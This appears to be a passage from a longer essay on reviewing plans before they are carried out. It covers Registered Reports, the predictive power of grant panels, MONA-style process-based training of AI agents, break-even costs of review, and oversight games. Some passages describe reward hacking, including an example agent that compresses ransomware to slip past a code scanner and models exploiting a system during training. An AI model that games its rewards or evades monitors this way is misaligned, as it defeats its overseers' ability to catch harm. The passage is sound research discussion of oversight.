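Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles. Many Registered Reports repeat earlier studies, often because somebody doubts them, but excluding these replications raised the figure for Registered Reports only to 50 per cent.

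The two groups mostly came from different journals, so O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, and counted every hypothesis. The researchers who classified the articles knew which format they were reading, which could have influenced their classifications. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* looks at sport and exercise science, which had only ten Registered Reports to study.

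| Comparison | Hypotheses supported in Registered Reports | In ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, all hypotheses, including partial support | 46% | 78% |
| Sport and exercise science, first hypothesis | 70% | 86% |

The gap is smaller in the matched comparison but still large. Publication bias and flexible analysis would both produce it, but other things might too. Researchers with a risky hypothesis have more to gain from a promise of publication, so they may choose the format more often. The format may also attract researchers who were already careful. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison cannot identify the cause. Nosek et al. (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial, which could separate the effect of the format from the effect of who chooses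 it.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, offers some evidence against the explanation that registered hypotheses are supported less often simply because they are riskier, since most scientists would consider nearly all of the field's hypotheses unlikely, registered or not. *Study preregistration* examines 38 studies whose researchers entered their plans in a public registry and later posted the results there. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in 71 papers without registered plans. If psychic abilities do not exist, selection and flexible analysis can make nearly half of a field's hypotheses appear supported even when almost none are true. Even 16 per cent is more than chance should produce, so registration may not have removed every source of error.

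### Filing a plan without a promise to publish

Many researchers only preregister a study, meaning they file a dated plan but still have to persuade a journal to publish the results. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues call the evidence for this practice mixed and the evidence for Registered Reports much clearer. The only study they cite of preregistration by itself compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group.

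This contrast suggests that writing a plan down does little if the reward still depends on the results. Researchers who only preregister still have a reason to look for a positive result, and they often depart from the plan. *Comparing dream to reality* found that only two of 27 preregistered studies followed the plan in every respect checked, and 24 contained at least one change that their authors had not fully disclosed.

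Registered Reports should follow their plans more closely, because reviewers have the approved plan in front of them when they read the finished article. However, The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published studies of brain activity fully followed their plans, and that count includes both Registered Reports and ordinary preregistrations. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, attributes the departures to busy researchers who don't bother to report small changes, and does not suspect fraud. The operations director could expect unreported changes even from an honest planning system unless somebody compared its orders with the plan she approved.

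A plan can also be too vague to constrain anyone. O'Mahony expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in Registered Reports than in ordinary articles, because reviewers had examined the hypotheses beforehand, but found no difference.

A low rate of positive results would not be a good sign if it came from weak experiments, which often miss real effects. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 353 researchers to judge 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how the researchers rated the papers on 19 criteria, eight of them before they knew the results. The researchers considered the Registered Reports much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. Several members of Soderberg's team worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes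 the format, though even the center's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* calls the evidence preliminary.

### Whether grant panels can predict results

A journal can judge either a study's plan or its results, but a research funder has to decide before there are any results, because the researchers need the money to do the study. *Reforming research funding* (2025) proposes making a study eligible for a grant once a journal has accepted its plan. But a journal's reviewers ask whether the study would give a trustworthy answer, whatever that answer is, while a grant panel also has to guess which answers will turn out to matter.

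The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score proposals and each proposal gets a percentile rank, with lower ranks being better. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, experience and institutions. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. So the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

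Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now funds few proposals below that. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would put them in the right order about 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations at all. Fang and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, each of a single NIH institute, that found no correlation between funded grants' scores and their output. By contrast, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a moderate correlation with citations among 227 projects from a different programme.

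The two analyses of the NIH data disagree less than their titles suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, so a difference of 15 per cent is about 43 citations. The standard deviation was 574, more than 13 times as large. Even a weak prediction would help a funder that spreads billions of dollars over thousands of grants, but it would be little use to someone who must choose between two good proposals, as the director usually does.

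### Restricted range

Nobody can observe what a rejected project would have produced, which is a difficulty for all of these studies. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, looked at 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17 per cent of them, and 97 per cent of those it funded had scores in the best 30 per cent. Comparing only proposals that reviewers liked makes the reviewers' judgement look worse than it is, an effect called restricted range.

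Lindner and Nakamura give the example of a test for selecting pilots. Among all applicants, the correlation between test scores and success in training was 0.64. Among the best-scoring 13 per cent, it was only 0.18. The correlation was lower because the smaller group excluded nearly all the applicants likely to fail, not because the test was any worse.

A standard formula estimates the size of the effect:

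> correlation among funded proposals = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all proposals, and u is the spread of scores among funded proposals divided by the spread among all proposals. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder funds the highest-scoring fifth, u is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.5 among all proposals would then shrink to 0.26 among the funded ones.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the correlation among all proposals from the correlation among funded ones. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 among funded proposals, which would correspond to about 0.19 among all proposals. This estimate is rough because citations do not follow a bell curve, but it suggests that restricted range explains part of the weak prediction and leaves much of it unexplained.

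Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, give other reasons not to blame the panels. Officials often negotiate changes after the review, so the funded project may differ from the one the panel scored. Citations are also a poor measure of scientific value, since researchers tend to cite striking positive results. Judging grant panels by citations brings back the bias that Registered Reports were meant to remove.

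The director's records would be misleading in the same way. If she carries out only the plans she likes, she will never learn which of the others would have worked, and neither will an AI forecaster trained on those records. She could find out more by occasionally trying a rejected plan, chosen at random from those that could do little harm.

### Proposals for unusual research

A study of funded grants cannot show whether a panel habitually rejects ideas like AlphaGo's move 37, because it leaves out the rejected proposals. For an experiment published in 2016, a leading research university therefore ran its own grant competition and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 scores. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. The random assignment makes it unlikely that novel proposals simply drew harsher reviewers. But the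 experiment did not measure later results, so it cannot show how many of the novel proposals deserved higher scores.

Li and Agha's results are more favourable to panels. Scores predicted the most influential work better than they predicted citations in general. A score ten points worse went with 22 per cent fewer papers in the top 0.1 per cent by citations. That makes it harder to argue that panels fund only safe, minor projects. Yet about 1 per cent of the grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile and were funded only because officials made an exception. Among these, the grants with the worst scores tended to receive more citations, apparently because the officials had recognised something in them that the panels had missed.

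*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels may be able to identify the top 2 per cent of proposals and the weak ones, but not to rank the good proposals in between, where the funding cutoff usually falls. Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers only pick out the best fifth, and that funders then choose among those by lottery or according to their priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. With a lottery, reviewers still reject bad proposals, but an unconventional proposal that passes review has the same chance of funding as a conventional one.

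### Rewarding a good test instead of a good result

Registered Reports succeed at checking a study's design. Reviewers can tell whether an experiment has enough participants and a fair comparison without knowing how it will turn out, and once they have accepted it, the researchers have much less reason to force a positive result. Grant panels must also predict how a project will turn out, and they are only slightly better than chance at ranking good proposals. Si and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared experts' scores for research ideas before and after someone carried them out. A journal's promise to publish does not make results easier to predict, though AI forecasters may do better than these reviewers.

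The director could copy the journals by asking the planning system to design a trial of its ordering formula in two warehouses, judging whether the trial would give a trustworthy answer, and giving the system the same score whether the formula saved or lost money. This would remove the system's incentive to alter the July figures, but also its incentive to propose formulas that work. The director would therefore have to choose which formulas deserved a trial, which would require predicting their results.

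## What advance review costs and whether it can compete

Deciding which formulas deserve a trial takes reviewers' time, and advance review has three other drawbacks. It delays plans, so a supplier's discount may expire while a document that takes 20 minutes to read sits unopened for three days. Reviewers also reject some good plans. And when a developer trains a system on reviewers' approval, the system may never learn good strategies that no reviewer would approve.

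A firm that only asks for permission before each plan spends time on reviews, delays its work and wrongly rejects some plans, but it can at least count the hours. It has no way to count the strategies that the system failed to learn in training, because there is no record of plans the system never proposes.

Skipping the review doesn't eliminate all of these costs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that someone still has to decide what the agent may do, make sure it keeps evidence while it works, validate the result and repair any damage. Mitchell and colleagues add that reading an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors, and that most organisations cannot afford to test multi-step agents thoroughly before using them. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that effective oversight can cost enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work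 on its own.

### Strategies that training never finds

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has this last drawback. An agent trained with it will not learn strategies that people cannot understand, whether harmful or brilliant. They say MONA will earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition", and that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with it. They still think it could produce agents better than any person, because an overseer can recognise a good action she would not have thought of.

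Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent trained to make money by using a computer. The agent discovers that it can earn money by emailing ransomware, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches the ransomware. Under ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, it has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code does not make a step look more useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria.

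In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of that time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They advised more monitoring first, except where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable. That advice looks less safe after OpenAI took over two months to notice that models in training were exploiting an internal system, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the exploitation.

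Byrnes expects the alignment tax to become extremely high. To explain why, Byrnes imagines a worker who believes, when writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent and that a manager will then judge whether sending it would have been sensible. Even a lazy employee knows that the recipient may reply next week, but a system trained only on approval would account for that reply only as far as the manager foresees it.

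Suppose this system is designing an aircraft and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but the manager has not done the work that led to it. She has to score it above a thousand or a million similar questions, not just confirm that it is reasonable, because the system has no reason of its own to prefer the one that helps the project. To do that, she might have to redo much of the project herself. Byrnes expects particular trouble with actions meant to gather information, because it is hard to show an outsider how the answer would help.

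Something like this happened on a small scale when Lightman and colleagues let labellers approve each next step of a maths solution, and many solutions got stuck taking reasonable steps that made no progress. But Byrnes is discussing future systems that acquire most of their ability through reinforcement learning, and he allows that the tax might be zero or negative for the systems of the time. A language model has already learned from human writing what useful engineering questions look like. The manager can also ask for reasons, or use an AI assistant that has read the whole project record. Byrnes worries that all these complaints may have good answers.

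Under MONA, the overseer can still see what has happened up to the step she is scoring, so late deliveries in April can change what she approves in May. But training cannot use April's deliveries to raise or lower the score for the order placed in March, so the system improves from experience only as far as its overseer does.

### Ways to reduce the tax

Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. If the operations director can judge a week's orders but not a quarter's, she might approve 13 weekly proposals that she would have refused as a single plan. Weekly review takes more of her time, and it does not help with a strategy whose individual steps look pointless.

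A developer can also pay for slow, expensive review during training and let the finished agent act without waiting for approval. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 judgements at £200 each would cost £2 million, or 2p for each of the agent's next 100 million actions. But training an agent on careful judgements doesn't mean anyone has approved a particular plan, so a firm that also wants plans approved before execution has to pay for that separately.

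The remaining option is to let training count some later rewards. For a chosen number of steps, M, the system maximises:

> reward now + γ·(reward one step later) + … + γᴹ·(reward M steps later) + the overseer's approval of the next action

With weekly orders and an M of 4, the system could learn from the next month's shortages that it had cut stocks too far, but it would get no direct credit for the July figures. A longer horizon usually makes the system more capable and gives it more opportunity for multi-step reward hacking. The trick in the loan experiment took only two steps, so even an M of 1 would have brought it back. Farquhar and colleagues add that later rewards still shape the system's later actions, which can indirectly affect its rewards within the window. They expect this effect to be less harmful than ordinary RL but hard to predict.

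It is unknown how much performance a large modern agent would lose under advance review. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* suggests that the main engineering problem is now to build approvers that have enough foresight but don't let reward hacking return.

### Why developers train on results

Ought argued in 2022 that outcome-based optimisation is an "attractor". Developers would be drawn to it whatever they thought about safety, because training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve that measure. Suppose a team builds a search engine from parts that each answer an understandable question, such as whether an author is an expert in the field. The team can then raise users' ratings by adjusting all the parts together, but the part that judged expertise may stop doing so.

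Ought pointed out that this had already happened in image recognition and language processing, where systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones. It thought process-based systems might also sustain themselves if they included evaluators that rejected any change that made the parts' roles less distinct, but that this arrangement would be much more fragile. Most software at the time used little machine learning, and Ought thought either approach could still prevail.

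Developers have since moved mostly towards scoring results, as Ought feared. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for right answers after having trouble with step rewards, and developers of coding agents train them on whether their programs pass tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

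Ought expected this too, predicting that outcome-based training would work best on short tasks with quick feedback, and that long-range forecasting, policy and planning would need process-based methods. In METR's latest tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training on advance judgments of proposals can take fewer resources than training on results when results are hard to obtain. Lin and colleagues scored most proposals with forecasts for this reason, and DeepSeek returned to grading written reasoning for proofs, which have no final number to check. Resource limits and convenience seem to explain these choices better than any general preference for scoring outcomes.

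MONA has a particular disadvantage in this competition because it gives up some of the reward that developers use to compare models. A company that compared only the training scores in the programming experiment would have chosen the wrong agent and could not have detected the mistake from those scores.

### A break-even example

Whether a firm should review plans before carrying them out is a simpler question. In an invented example, an AI system proposes 1,000 plans. Ten are harmful and would each do 500 units of damage, while the other 990 are good and worth 10 units each. A review costs 1 unit per plan, catches 60 per cent of the harmful plans and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones.

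The reviewers stop six harmful plans, which prevents 3,000 units of damage. The reviews cost 1,000 units, and the firm loses another 495 by rejecting 49.5 good plans on average. The total cost is therefore 1,495 units, which leaves the firm 1,505 units better off.

Now suppose the firm could notice and repair 80 per cent of the damage afterwards at no cost. Each harmful plan would then do only 100 units of lasting damage, so stopping six would save 600. Review would still cost 1,495, so the firm would be 895 units worse off than if it had let every plan go ahead.

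In general, reviewing a plan is worthwhile if:

> chance it is harmful × chance of catching it × damage that nobody could repair
>
> is greater than
>
> cost of the review + chance it is good × chance of wrongly rejecting it × value of a good plan

With the original numbers, the benefit of review is 3 units per plan and the cost is 1.495. If only one number changes, the benefit still exceeds the cost as long as the firm could repair less than about half the damage, more than about one plan in 200 is harmful, and reviewers catch more than 30 per cent of the harmful plans. If delay costs 2 units per plan, it adds about 2,000 units to the total cost, which then exceeds the benefit.

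The formula favours reviewing plans that could do severe and permanent damage, but only if reviewers have a reasonable chance of recognising the danger. If the director would miss a supplier's coming bankruptcy 99 times out of 100, another hour of reading is a poor use of her time, however serious the bankruptcy would be. She would do better to limit the size of the orders or ask the supplier for its accounts.

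A firm may also skip a review whose total benefits exceed its cost. If suppliers and customers bear 60 per cent of the damage, review saves the firm only 1,200 units but costs it 1,495. Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips the review can charge less. Liability or a legal requirement to review would change the firm's calculation, as in Shavell's model of accidents.

### Longer tasks and cheaper reviewers

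AI agents can now work for much longer on one instruction. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours.

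*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, while an error in estimating how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's method with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates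 were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Reviewing a plan takes a smaller share of the total time when the task is longer. The 18 minutes that developers spent on a Waypoint plan would be 6 per cent of a five-hour task but less than 1 per cent of a 40-hour one. But a plan of the same length contains less detail about each hour of a longer task, so the agent has to make more decisions that nobody reviewed.

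Approving every action becomes less practical as tasks get longer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but after approving 300 harmless actions is likely to approve a malicious one out of habit. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. In the break-even example, if reviewing all 1,000 plans tired the reviewers so much that they caught only 25 per cent of the harmful ones, they would prevent 1,250 units of damage at a cost of 1,495.

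AI reviewers do not tire, and they are getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of reviewing 1,000 plans fell that much with no loss of accuracy, it would drop from 1,000 units to 77. The 495 units lost by rejecting good plans would bring the total to 572, and review would just pay for itself even if 80 per cent of the damage were repairable. Cheaper computing does not reduce the loss from rejecting good plans, so AI review would also have to become more accurate to help much more.

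### Reviewing only some plans

A firm can avoid much of the expense by choosing which plans to review. The table extends the invented example to four schemes. It assumes that a risk ranking puts eight of the ten harmful plans among the top 100. It also assumes that trying a plan at a tenth of full size costs 1 unit in delay, does a tenth of the damage if the plan is harmful, and reveals the problem in seven of the ten harmful plans.

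| Scheme | Damage prevented | Cost | Net gain | Net gain if 80% of damage is repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every plan | 3,000 | 1,495 | 1,505 | −895 |
| Review the 100 riskiest plans | 2,400 | 146 | 2,254 | 334 |
| Review 100 plans chosen at random | 300 | 150 | 150 | −90 |
| Try every plan at a tenth of its size first | 3,150 | 1,000 | 2,150 | −370 |

Reviewing the riskiest plans is the only scheme that yields a net gain in both cases. It is also the least vulnerable to competition, because a rival that reviews nothing saves 146 units instead of 1,495. But the gain depends on how well the ranking identifies risky plans, and a ranking no better than chance would reduce it to that of the random sample.

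Recent guidance on AI agents also favours selective review. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating attention before changes that are serious and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the one who delegated the task. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that people set limits on what an application may do and that software outside the agents enforce them. The application would pause for human approval at chosen points, such as before an irreversible action. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that too much oversight reduces efficiency and makes the reviews worse.

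The timing of these pauses matters as well as their number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that people are most useful when the agent reaches an important decision or something unusual happens. It also points out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible has merely notified the person.

Staged execution works best when problems appear early and at small scale. The director could use the new formula in one warehouse for a month, much as physicians in Utah's acne pilot approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before moving to later checks. But one warehouse's orders might not strain the valve supplier, and the trial would then miss the bankruptcy that the full plan would cause.

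Random audits can show whether the risk ranking works, because they include plans the ranking rated as safe. Auditing 50 of the 1,000 plans gives about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten harmful ones, and auditing 200 gives about an 89 per cent chance. Audits after execution come too late to prevent the damage they find. In training, a developer can score a random sample of proposals before anyone carries them out. If the system cannot tell which proposals the overseer will read, training pushes it to make all of them look good to her.

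### Systems that choose when to ask

An agent could also learn to ask for review when needed. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game in which an agent and a person choose their actions at the same time.

| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

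The person cannot stop an agent that does not ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent situations where intervening by force is impossible or too expensive, so safety depends on the agent's reasons for asking.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone more often cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The main condition is that any gain the agent makes by changing its own behaviour equals the change in a shared quantity, which is also part of the person's value. They also assume that asking is a burden, which prevents a loss in the rest of the person's value from cancelling that gain. They do not expect these conditions to hold naturally, and treat them as requirements for whoever sets the agent's rewards and penalties.

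In one test, researchers added lava to a grid after an agent had learned a route across it. The overseer did not know the agent's goal and chose at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask when it came near the lava, the overseer learned to step in there, and the agent completed its task without a safety violation. The researchers then trained two language models, one of them playing the person, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and violations fell in those tasks too.

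The overseer in the grid could help without understanding the plan because it could recognise lava. The method also relies on a penalty for safety violations, so somebody has to be able to identify violations during training. An ordering system trained this way could learn to ask before placing the kinds of order that people had already marked as harmful. If nobody had traced a supplier's bankruptcy to an order, the penalty would not have trained the system to ask about the valves.
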